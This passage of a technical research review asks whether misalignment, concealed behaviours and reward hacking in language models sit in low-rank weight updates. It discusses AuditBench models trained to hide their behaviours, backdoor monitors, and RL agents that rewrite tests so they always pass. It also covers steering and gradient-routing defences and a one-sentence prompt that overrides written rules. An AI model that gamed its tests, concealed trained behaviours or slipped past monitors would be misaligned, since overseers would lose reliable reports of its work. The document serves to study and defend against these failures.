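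GPT-4o is the hardest case for the two-route explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code and it became broadly misaligned, though less so than with bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt describe this as full fine-tuning, the same method that left Qwen2.5-32B nearly unaffected by the same data. They suggest that code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o. This could be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance. If the distance can differ in every model, the explanation can also be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

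Betley and colleagues' original GPT-4o result doesn't settle the matter, because they trained the model through OpenAI's public service. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post about that experiment, says the service certainly uses some parameter-efficient method, which trains far fewer numbers than the full model contains, but the team doesn't know which one. So the counterexample depends on Wang and colleagues' models and on Drake and Eberstadt's description of how OpenAI trained them.

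### Easy to reach does not mean low rank

Whatever explains the curves, a rank-1 adapter that causes misalignment shows only that the behavior is easy to reach from the original model. Other updates that cause it may have much higher rank.

For example, suppose an update to one matrix is a sum of 100 perpendicular rank-1 pieces with strengths x₁ to x₁₀₀, and the model becomes misaligned whenever the strengths add up to more than 1. A rank-1 adapter can cause this with x₁ = 1.1 and the other strengths at 0. Full fine-tuning can cause it with a rank-100 update in which every piece has strength 0.011, which gives the same total. Removing the first piece lowers the total to 0 in the first model, which repairs it, but only to 1.089 in the second, which stays misaligned.

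The single-layer adapters show that changes to different weights can produce similar behavior. An adapter in either layer 21 or layer 41 made the same model misaligned, with the other layer's weights unchanged. Deleting one of these adapters would restore the original model, but a defender couldn't learn from that which weights to change in a model trained through the other layer.

This difficulty remains even when updates shift activations in similar directions. Nghiem and colleagues tracked how training shifted activations along seven traits, such as honesty and harmlessness. The direction of the shift hardly changed with rank. The pooled cosine was 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16 and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. Full fine-tuning shifted activations in nearly the same direction. Updates of very different rank can therefore have similar effects on activations, at least when measured along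 only seven traits. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless math problems produced a smaller shift in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, so the shared direction isn't specific to misalignment.

The fully fine-tuned medical models are a better test of whether misbehavior is low rank, because their training didn't require low-rank weight changes and about a fifth of their answers were misaligned.

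## Measuring the rank of a finished weight update

Researchers can also measure the rank of a weight update after training has finished. If training was free to choose any rank, this tests claim (d) directly. The procedure needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the model it started from. Subtract the original weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix, compute the SVD of each difference, and read the stable rank from the singular values. Then keep only the R largest pieces of each difference, add them to the original matrix, and test the behavior again:

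W_R = W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

If the model misbehaves as much at R = 1 as it does with the full update, one direction per matrix is enough to produce the misbehavior.

### Why the behavior has to be tested again

The last step matters more than the singular values because a small piece can carry the behavior, as in the earlier medical example, while many other pieces may contribute nothing to it. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues examined an attention matrix of Llama-2-7B after full training on code. The matrix needed about 2,000 of its 4,096 pieces to reach 90% of its variance, and the update had a similarly flat spectrum. But adding slight random noise to a weight matrix gave similar spectra. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding an update may take a higher rank than the task requires.

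Truncation also makes the update smaller, and the effect of size is easy to mistake for an effect of rank. Suppose an update consists of 100 perpendicular pieces of equal size. Keeping 25 of them keeps a quarter of the energy (the squared length), so the truncated update is half as long. If misalignment then falls, the cause could be the 75 missing directions or the smaller size. Multiplying the full update by 0.5 gives the same length with no directions missing. If that model misbehaves as little as the truncated one, removing the directions mattered only because it shrank the update.

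Finally, truncation tests whether the largest pieces are enough to produce the behavior. A defender who plans to delete those pieces needs the opposite test, which removes them and keeps the rest.

### Hidden behaviors in AuditBench

Auditors, who search models for unintended behaviors, need practice models whose hidden behavior is known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half learned their behavior from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The other half learned from 3,000 chat transcripts demonstrating the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of the models readily admitted the behavior when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to conceal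 it, each with one of two methods.

Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, applied rank truncation to these models. In a document-trained adapter that they examined in detail, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the largest piece of each held at least half of its energy. They hypothesized that this piece carries the hidden behavior and that the smaller ones carry the concealment. If so, keeping only the largest piece would leave a model that has the behavior but no longer hides it.

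The researchers cut every adapter matrix to rank 1 and asked each model 15 general questions inviting a confession. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts.

One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. With its full adapter, it confessed only to hedging too much on uncertain topics. At rank 1, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

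The high success rate is less striking because the behavior of document-trained models is easy to detect. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, an auditing agent without access to the weights identified the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of document-trained models. It used a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with those for truncation. Naphade and colleagues also tried a second method, which amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's word predictions and those of a reference model, and it worked about as well as truncation. Auditors can therefore expose these behaviors without relying on low rank. Isolating the effect of truncation would require having GPT-5 read the same models' answers to the same 15 questions with their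 full adapters in place.

### Confession and behavior

The low success rate on transcript-trained models doesn't show that their behavior has high rank. The 15 questions mainly test whether a model can describe its behavior, and a model can learn a behavior without being able to describe it. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%. At best, truncation undoes the concealment training, so it can't extract a description the model never learned. Truncation also tended to fail on behaviors that appear only in particular contexts, such as poisoning training data, and to succeed on those that appear in ordinary conversation.

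Sheshadri and colleagues have a separate test that puts a model in 50 scenarios and scores whether it shows the behavior. Running this test on the rank-1 models would show whether the behavior itself survives truncation for both kinds of training.

Naphade and colleagues suggest a second reason for the gap. Stable ranks were somewhat higher in the transcript-trained adapters, so the behavior and the concealment may be less neatly separated in those adapters. Their hypothesis about what each piece encodes is untested, and they acknowledge that they have no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate two behaviors this way.

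The way Sheshadri and colleagues built the models may have made the separation unusually easy. They trained the concealment as a second adapter, with the first one frozen, and then added the two together:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Suppose that in some matrix the behavior adapter is 3u₁v₁ᵀ and the concealment adapter is u₂v₂ᵀ. If the two read from perpendicular directions and write to perpendicular directions, the SVD of their sum returns these two pieces, and truncation to rank 1 keeps the behavior and drops the concealment. If the concealment adapter were larger, truncation would keep the concealment and drop the behavior. If both adapters read from the same direction v, their sum is (3u₁ + u₂)vᵀ, which already has rank 1, so truncation removes nothing.

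The relative sizes of the adapters could therefore explain much of the gap between documents and transcripts. Both kinds of behavior adapter trained for one pass over the data, with the same learning rate and eight examples per step, so the document adapters trained for 5,000 steps and the transcript adapters for 750. With more steps, the document adapters may have grown larger relative to the concealment adapters. A model that learned to misbehave and to hide it in the same training run would have no separate adapters for the SVD to recover.

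Naphade and colleagues also truncated the adapter of a model with many hidden behaviors. The model was trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, which is a model that scores answers during training. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to numbers written with a decimal place, even for a count of push-ups. The adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those in AuditBench. With ten guesses allowed, GPT-5 identified none of the biases at rank 1, three at rank 2 and three at rank 3. It suggested reward models as the common cause only at rank 3. These results fit the idea that more behaviors need more directions, but they come from one adapter and a few correct guesses. Without the same test on the full adapter, it's also unclear whether truncation helped GPT-5 find the biases.

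The top singular vectors of a weight update can help detect a behavior even if they don't contain all of it. *Watch the Weights* monitors how closely a running model's activations align with these vectors. On models with a backdoor, which misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, this stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. A monitor only needs a direction that becomes active when the behavior occurs, which is easier to find than a direction whose removal stops the behavior.

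### How LoRA shapes the spectrum

All the AuditBench behaviors came from LoRA adapters, so the training method may have caused the low stable ranks. The behavior adapters could have used up to 64 directions per matrix, so the rank limit alone doesn't explain stable ranks between 1 and 2. But LoRA can produce updates of much lower rank than its limit allows.

The clearest evidence comes from Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured the effective rank of each update. Effective rank is another continuous count of directions:

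effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Effective rank gives small singular values more weight than stable rank does. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.6 and the stable rank is 1.2.

Full fine-tuning consistently produced updates with an effective rank above 400. A LoRA adapter of rank 768 could represent any update to this model's square attention matrices, yet its effective rank stayed below 50 when the scaling constant was fixed at 8. Scaling the constant in proportion to the rank raised the effective rank above 100, with the same model, task and nominal rank.

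A rank-1 adapter reached 86.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 87.5% from full fine-tuning. One direction per matrix is therefore enough to learn the task, although full fine-tuning used hundreds.

The first training step shows where the difference comes from. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix. Each token in the batch contributes a rank-1 piece to G, so a batch of many tokens can give G a high rank. With learning rate η, a plain gradient step in full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values A₀, so with a scaling factor s its first step is

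ΔW = −ηs² G A₀ᵀA₀

Multiplying an input by A₀ᵀA₀ removes every part of it outside the few random directions set by the rows of A₀. Later steps adjust A as well, but the update never depends on more input directions than A has rows.

The leading directions of a LoRA update can also reveal little about what it learned. The intruder dimensions described earlier are large singular vectors of the finished matrix that are unlike any in the original. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on math with a rank-256 adapter and shrank the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's general abilities. The largest new direction was therefore mostly a side effect. In a rank-1 adapter, the intruder has to contain the learned skill, and shrinking it to a tenth of its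 size in RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 18.7%.

Whether intruders appear depends on an update's strength as well as its rank. *The Intruder Threshold* calculates how strong an adapter must be to produce an intruder, using only the original matrix's singular values. Two adapters with the same directions can therefore leave different spectra in the finished matrices if one is stronger.

### Truncating full fine-tunes

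Full fine-tuning avoids these problems because the method does not limit the rank. But Biderman and colleagues measured their high ranks after much longer training runs, and they did not test the truncated updates on a task.

Drake and Eberstadt ran this test on a shorter fine-tune in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They truncated the update of the Qwen2.5-32B model that became misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and collected 800 answers at each rank. Misalignment rose steadily with rank and came close to the untruncated update's rate of about 22% by rank 256. For a model trained on good medical advice, the misalignment rate stayed near zero at each of the four ranks they tested, from 1 to 64.

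This is the most direct evidence against claim (d), because the misalignment was strong and the training could have produced a low-rank update. Drake and Eberstadt describe the misalignment as distributed and high-rank. It certainly isn't rank 1, but 256 directions are only 5% of the 5,120 that a matrix as wide as the model's residual stream could use. Someone deleting directions from the update would still have to deal with hundreds in every matrix.

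The gradual rise could also come partly from the growing size of the update. Each added piece makes the update larger as well as adding a direction, and Drake and Eberstadt do not report results for the full update scaled down to the same size. The experiment used only one training run. Because it kept the largest pieces first, it can't rule out that a few smaller pieces cause most of the misalignment.

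Looking for the misalignment direction in the weights without running the model worked less well. Drake and Eberstadt measured how strongly each update projects onto that direction compared with a random direction. The medical update scored 2.40 on the misalignment direction and 2.00 on a sentiment direction. The projection therefore barely distinguished misalignment from sentiment, even though about a fifth of the model's answers were misaligned.

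Drake and Eberstadt used truncation to look for hidden misalignment in their fully fine-tuned insecure-code model. The model showed almost no misalignment, but training might have strengthened the misalignment direction and then suppressed its effect with smaller changes. If so, keeping only the largest pieces of the update would uncover the misalignment, much as Naphade and colleagues hoped to uncover concealed behavior. Drake and Eberstadt added back the R largest pieces, recorded the average shift in the model's activations, and computed the cosine between that shift and the misalignment direction.

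| Update | Pieces kept per matrix | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 1 | −0.12 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 32 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | all | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | all | −0.04 |
| Rank-32 LoRA, insecure code | all | +0.14 |

The cosine was negative at every rank tested, so truncating the update revealed no hidden movement toward misalignment. But the SVD orders components by size, not by when they formed, so this is only indirect evidence about what happened during training. The checkpoint measurements described earlier are more convincing evidence of that. The secure-code update also had a negative cosine, so the sign isn't specific to insecure code.

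The behavioral version of the test was inconclusive about the rank of misalignment, because the code model had too little misalignment to recover. Truncated insecure-code updates produced at most 1.5% misaligned answers, and truncated secure-code updates produced a similar small increase.

### Do different updates share directions?

A misbehavior could also be low-dimensional across models, if the weight updates from different harmful datasets lie along the same few directions. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, argues that they do. It compares updates from several datasets that cause emergent misalignment and reports relatively high cosine similarities between them and shared lower-dimensional subspaces.

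To compare subspaces, take the k leading singular vectors of each update as the columns of two matrices, U₁ and U₂. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles, which describe how the subspaces are tilted against each other. An angle of zero means that they share a direction, and 90 degrees means that a direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other. A common measure of overlap is the average squared cosine:

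overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The floor of a room and one of its walls share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their overlap is 50%. Two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 32/5,120, or 0.6%, on average. An overlap of 10% would therefore be 16 times the level expected by chance, but 90% would still be unshared.

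Random subspaces are too weak a baseline for adapters trained from the same model, because these adapters can overlap more than random subspaces do without sharing a behavior. Two adapters that start from the same random seed begin with the same A₀, so at first they read from the same directions even if their training data are unrelated. Adapters with different seeds still learn from the same model's activations, and if those activations contain a large component that is present for nearly every input, both updates will tend to read from it. The directions an update writes to are therefore better evidence of shared behavior than the directions it reads from.

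Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter when comparing activation shifts. Random adapters scored 0.11, while chance was 0.014. A score of 0.15 would have been more than ten times chance but hardly better than random adapters. Adapters trained on matched harmless data would be the stricter control for weights too.

The workshop paper also interpolates between misaligned models. If two datasets give updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, the models in between have weights

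W + (1 − t)Δ₁ + tΔ₂, with t between 0 and 1

The interpolated models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. The paper takes this as evidence that the updates are functionally equivalent, but updates with no directions in common can give the same result. Suppose Δ₁ and Δ₂ are perpendicular and each raises the model's tendency to give misaligned answers by 1. If the effects add up, the model halfway between them gets 0.5 from each update, for a total of 1. Interpolation therefore shows that the two updates don't interfere much with each other, but not that they use the same directions.

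Nadaf found signs of interference when adding updates at full strength instead of averaging them. The sum of four adapters, each trained on a different harmful dataset, raised the probability of misaligned answers by less than three of the four adapters each did alone. This is weak evidence against a shared direction, because the measure levels off quickly and a model trained on a mixture of harmless data scored almost as high as the sum. A stronger test would be to take the leading directions from one fully fine-tuned model's update, keep only those directions in another model's update, and measure whether the second model still misbehaves.

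## Testing reward hacking learned by reinforcement learning

The misaligned models in the previous sections learned from written examples of bad answers. A model that learns to hack its reward during reinforcement learning (RL) has no such examples to copy. It writes several answers to each task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Most of the RL experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

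advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight answers fail a programming task and score 0, while the eighth rewrites the tests and scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the eighth answer has an advantage of 2.6 and the others have −0.4. The update makes rewriting the tests more likely but doesn't favor an honest solution, because the group didn't contain one.

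Whether a model learns to hack therefore depends on what it happens to try and on how hard the task is to solve honestly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, overwrite the function that tested their solutions to programming problems, though the prompt never suggested doing so. At first the models rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. After about 10 training steps they went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded. After about 25 steps they began rewriting the tests again, this time so that they only printed a message and always passed. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking.

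The hack also varies with the environment. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) fits separate probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) for a coding environment and a medical chat environment where the loophole involves sycophancy. *HARVE* (2026) studies reward models and computes one direction for each known pattern of hacking. These directions overlap but are not identical. The method keeps nearly every dimension they span, so the dimension of the resulting "hacking subspace" depends mostly on how many patterns were listed.

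Finally, hacking shares most of its steps with honest work. An agent that cheats on a programming task still reads the instructions, writes code, edits files and runs tests. A direction that separates hacking transcripts from honest ones has to come from the few steps where they differ.

### Honest training is low rank too

If RL updates are low rank whatever the model learns, we learn little about hacking from finding a low-rank update in a hacking model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on reasoning tasks with RL that could change every weight. They kept only the largest SVD component of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the size of the full update, so that a difference in size wouldn't affect the comparison. On average, the models with these rank-1 updates reached 99.17% of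 the fully trained models' accuracy.

That figure is the rank-1 version's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, so it overstates how much of the improvement survived. If training raised a model from 60% to 80% and its rank-1 version scored 79.3%, the ratio would be 99%, but the rank-1 version would have kept 96.5% of the gain. Even the untrained model would have a ratio of 75%. Still, one direction per matrix clearly accounts for most of what these models learned. Updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) needed more pieces and were 10 to 100 times larger than those from RL. The medical model that needed up to 256 pieces per matrix learned by supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't a fair comparison for a hacking model trained by RL.

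Cai and colleagues also added other pieces of the update, each on its own. The largest piece improved reasoning most, but several of the next largest also improved it considerably. If hacking updates have the same structure, a defender who deleted the largest piece would leave several others that also push the model toward hacking.

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, limited the rank during training instead. They trained the Qwen3-8B base model with RL on hard math problems, varying only the LoRA rank.

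| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning with the same seed reached 77.3%, so rank 1 was enough to learn hard math. The collapse at high ranks looks like a training failure, not a sign that math has to be low rank. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate at every rank, and cite another team that saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Two other adapters, DoRA and QuanTA, produced updates with much higher effective rank, and both reached 84.0% with the same seed. Over three seeds, they averaged 74% to 75%, close to full fine-tuning's 73%.

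Effective rank didn't predict success within LoRA either. It was 4.7 at rank 8, 13.8 at rank 64 and 18.0 at rank 256, so the rank-256 model, which failed, used more directions than the two that worked. The formula here uses squared singular values, which gives small singular values less weight than the version in the previous section. The same honest skill can evidently come with a low-rank or high-rank update, depending on the training method.

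In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, RL also shifted activations mostly along a few directions. Training on arithmetic problems raised accuracy from 69% to 84% while changing each weight matrix by only about 0.03%. In the early to middle layers, one direction accounted for 40% to 50% of the resulting shift in activations, and five directions for 60% to 77%. Random weight changes of the same size moved the activations of deep layers about 1% as much as RL did.

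These percentages come from the model that learned honest arithmetic, and were measured while it read correct answers. The same project later trained a model to exploit a bug in the grader, but the researcher did not repeat the measurement on that model, so the percentages don't show whether hacking is low rank.

### The update turns when hacking begins

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied the direction of weight updates instead of their rank. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems, with and without a loophole in the prompt. For each matrix, they compared the leading output direction of the update (u₁ in its SVD) at step 20 with the one at step 80. The average cosine between the two was about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers had cosines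 below 0.1. The five leading directions showed the same gap between runs.

Deng and colleagues interpret this as hacking drifting away from a stable path of learning. A simpler explanation is that the model changed strategy between the measurements at steps 20 and 80, since with ordinary RL it was already exploiting the loophole on most problems after about 50 steps. Any run that changes strategy halfway might turn in the same way, even one that switches from one honest method to another. Deng and colleagues did not include such a run. They also did not truncate the hacking model's update to see whether the hack survived, which a test of claim (d) would require.

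They did use the idea to build a defense. They first trained the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data and took the K leading output directions of that update, u₁ to u_K, with their singular values. During RL, they replaced the gradient G of each matrix with

G′ = α₁u₁u₁ᵀG + … + α_K u_K u_KᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

The factor uᵢuᵢᵀ keeps only the part of the gradient that writes along uᵢ, and αᵢ gives more weight to directions that mattered more in clean training. Suppose K is 2 and the singular values are 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the gradient writes 4u₁ + 4u₂ + 10u₃ for some input, with u₃ perpendicular to u₁ and u₂, the projected gradient writes 3u₁ + u₂. That step doesn't strengthen a hack that depends on writing along u₃, even though the original gradient wrote mostly in that direction.

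The table gives the true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured on problems without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The alternatives in the second and third rows discourage unstable updates but don't restrict direction.

| Training method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
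| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

This is a large effect, but it may delay hacking rather than prevent it. Their batch settings give about 95 steps per epoch, so the last column shows the models after about 190 steps. They report that the rank-5 and rank-10 runs stayed free of hacking until step 200, and only the rank-1 run did so for 400 steps.

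Projection also discards most of the gradient, which could slow all learning, including hacking. The experiments lack the obvious control, projection onto a random subspace of the same rank. The method restricts only the directions an update can write to, so the model could still learn a hack that writes along clean directions in response to different inputs.

The defense reverses the usual assumption by treating honest learning as low rank and hacking as whatever lies outside that subspace. The defender needs clean examples but doesn't have to find the hack or assume that all hacks share a direction.

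### Capping a hacking direction in long agent runs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic test in activation space. The researchers used 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working as a coding agent, some of them 120 turns long. The coding tasks' tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. It cheated in 42 transcripts. The researchers didn't train the model to hack, so we can't tell how much of the tendency came from RL.

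Another language model labeled each sentence-length segment of the transcripts, identifying those where the model planned or carried out a hack and those where it explicitly declined one. For each kind, Meek and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the rest of the transcript from the average for those segments, which gave a hack vector and a decline vector. The cosine between the two vectors was +0.35, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

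They suggest that both vectors largely represent being about to act. A model usually decides to cheat, or not to, near the end of its reasoning and shortly before it edits a file or submits its work. The cosine determines how much the vectors share. After scaling both to length 1, we can write them as

hack = 0.82s + 0.57u, decline = 0.82s − 0.57u

where s is the shared direction and u, perpendicular to it, is the direction of their difference. The squares 0.82² and 0.57² are about 0.67 and 0.33, so two thirds of the hack vector's squared length has nothing to do with the choice between hacking and declining. Someone who removed the hack vector itself would mostly be removing "about to act".

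Meek and colleagues therefore used u, where the shared part cancels. But declining a hack often means submitting a failing solution and ending the task, so pushing the model away from hacking along u also pushes it toward finishing. They confirmed this with a separate "approach to action" direction built from turns that involved neither hacking nor declining.

They then capped the activations along u while the model reasoned:

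h′ = h − max(0, h·u − τ)u

With the cap τ at −4, a state whose component along u is 2 moves down to −4, and one at −7 stays where it is. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount. Besides u, they tested a vector they had optimized to make honest sentences more likely and hacking sentences less likely. They ran each setting on 30 tasks with two seeds, for 60 runs per setting. The last column of the table shows how often the model solved the original tasks with correct tests.

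| Intervention | Hacked (%) | Submitted honestly (%) | Solved original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap u at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap u at −4 | 5 | 78 | 77 |
| Cap u at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap u at −12 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Subtract 6u | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Add optimized vector, strength 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Cap optimized vector at −8 | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

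Hacking fell steadily as the cap got lower, which is good evidence that u affects the behavior. It is less certain whether capping reduces ability. With 60 runs, a solve rate of 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 83%, which is too wide to detect a loss of a few points, and the apparent gain to 82% could be chance. Capping was designed to disturb the model less than plain subtraction, but it didn't clearly work better.

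Rules in the prompt worked about as well as most of the vectors. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are easier to defeat, and they showed that adding one sentence that told the model to disregard such rules undid most of the benefit. But they report no tests of capping against the same sentence.

The direction transferred partly to tasks other than coding. On 309 natural-language prompts that invite reward hacking, the unmodified model hacked 42% of the time. Subtracting u lowered this to 28%, with 1% of answers degenerate, but required 24 units of u, compared with 2 to 8 on code. Adding the optimized vector from the coding tasks lowered hacking to 23%, with 11% of answers degenerate. Each intervention alone therefore left more than half of the hacking in place. Retraining the optimized vector to promote sentences better suited to the new prompts lowered hacking to between 6% and 12%.

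When Meek and colleagues added the same direction, u, while the model wrote short stories, the protagonists lied more often. Subtracting u had a weaker opposite effect. The direction therefore affects more than reward hacking, which counts against claim (e), although a defender may not mind that subtracting it also makes characters more honest.

### Tracking a hack is easier than stopping it

Wu and Tang derived their directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. They wrote 80 pairs for each of three concepts: taking an illegitimate shortcut, deceiving an evaluator, and being aware of an evaluation. They used 60 pairs to compute each direction and the other 20 to check it. As the two small models learned to rewrite their tests, the movement of their activations along the shortcut direction tracked the hacking rate. Movement along the other two directions tracked the rate less closely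 and less consistently.

Researchers often measure how well a direction separates hacks from other answers with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack. Guessing gives 50%. The shortcut direction reached 97.0%, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 51% to 57%. The last three are stricter controls than random directions.

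The shortcut direction was almost identical before and after RL, with cosines of at least 0.99. Training seems to have made the models rely more on something they already represented, much as fine-tuning did with GPT-4o's persona features. But RL usually changes weights so little that directions computed from the same sentences would probably stay similar anyway.

Removing the direction worked much less well than tracking it. After ordinary training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time. When Wu and Tang removed the positive part of its activations along the shortcut direction while it generated its training answers, the rate was still 72.3%. When they instead reduced the reward for answers that scored high on the direction, the rate fell to 24.9%. The corresponding rates for Llama-3.2-3B were 78.9%, 53.4% and 15.1%. Wu and Tang think the models learned to get around the blocked direction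 during training, which is plausible but untested. Claim (b) can therefore fail badly even for a direction with an AUC of 97%.

The penalty was also only slightly better than a simpler one that reduced the reward whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 judged an answer to be a hack. The simpler penalty gave rates of 31.6% and 23.6%.

Simple checks can outperform a probe when the hack is obvious. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher planted a wrong answer in the prompt that the faulty grader accepted, and within about five training steps the 0.5-billion-parameter model was copying it every time. A probe detected the copying with an AUC of 99.8%. Comparing the answer with the planted number detected it perfectly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 98%. Before the model began to write, the probe's AUC was 56.5%, little better than chance. The researcher also changed the grader to require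 written steps, hoping for a better-disguised hack, but the model learned to solve the problems honestly.

Other probes use more than one direction. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) trained a classifier to distinguish models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. These were Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the classifier used the principal components of their sparse-autoencoder features. Its score rose with the share of hacking examples when it was tested on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, which it hadn't seen in training.

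This is weak evidence about how many dimensions hacking occupies. The classifier learned which model produced an activation, not whether the model was hacking at that moment, so it could rely on any difference between the two training sets. The models also learned from written examples rather than through RL.

A later study, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), shows why that distinction matters. Wilhelm and Kao ran such models as agents in a text-based household game with added loopholes, such as the option to choose an easier grader. When they tried to predict whether the agent's next action would be bad in any way, hacking activation alone improved average precision over guessing by 0.020. Combining it with the model's uncertainty and information about the situation raised the gain to 0.164.

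Activation alone did better at predicting explicit exploits, with a gain of 0.109. But the Qwen model that exploited the loopholes most, which was trained on half hacking and half ordinary examples, did not have the highest hacking activation. An agent can only use a loophole where one exists, so the same internal state can be harmless at one step and lead to a hack at the next.

### Giving hacks their own parameters

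The methods above look for hacking during or after training. Gradient routing instead aims to confine it to weights chosen in advance. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of new neurons to every MLP of a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. A monitor checked each answer during RL. Answers flagged as hacks updated only the discardable neurons, while all other answers updated both sets. The researchers also trained only the neurons they planned to keep on separate tasks without loopholes. At the end, they deleted the discardable neurons.

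They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns a solution and the function that tests it. The model can cheat by making the test trivial, removing a rule from the test, or replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor detected only trivial tests. When they penalized the answers it flagged, the model stopped writing trivial tests and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of answers during training. After they deleted the discardable neurons, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

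The result depended on the routing. When both sets of neurons learned from every answer, deleting one set still left hacking at about 22%. A single steering vector, added during training and removed afterward, reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

The method also seemed to work on a larger model. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, with a fifth of those hacks labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the fine-tuned model never did, while the original model cheated about 30% of the time. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with a single training run per method.

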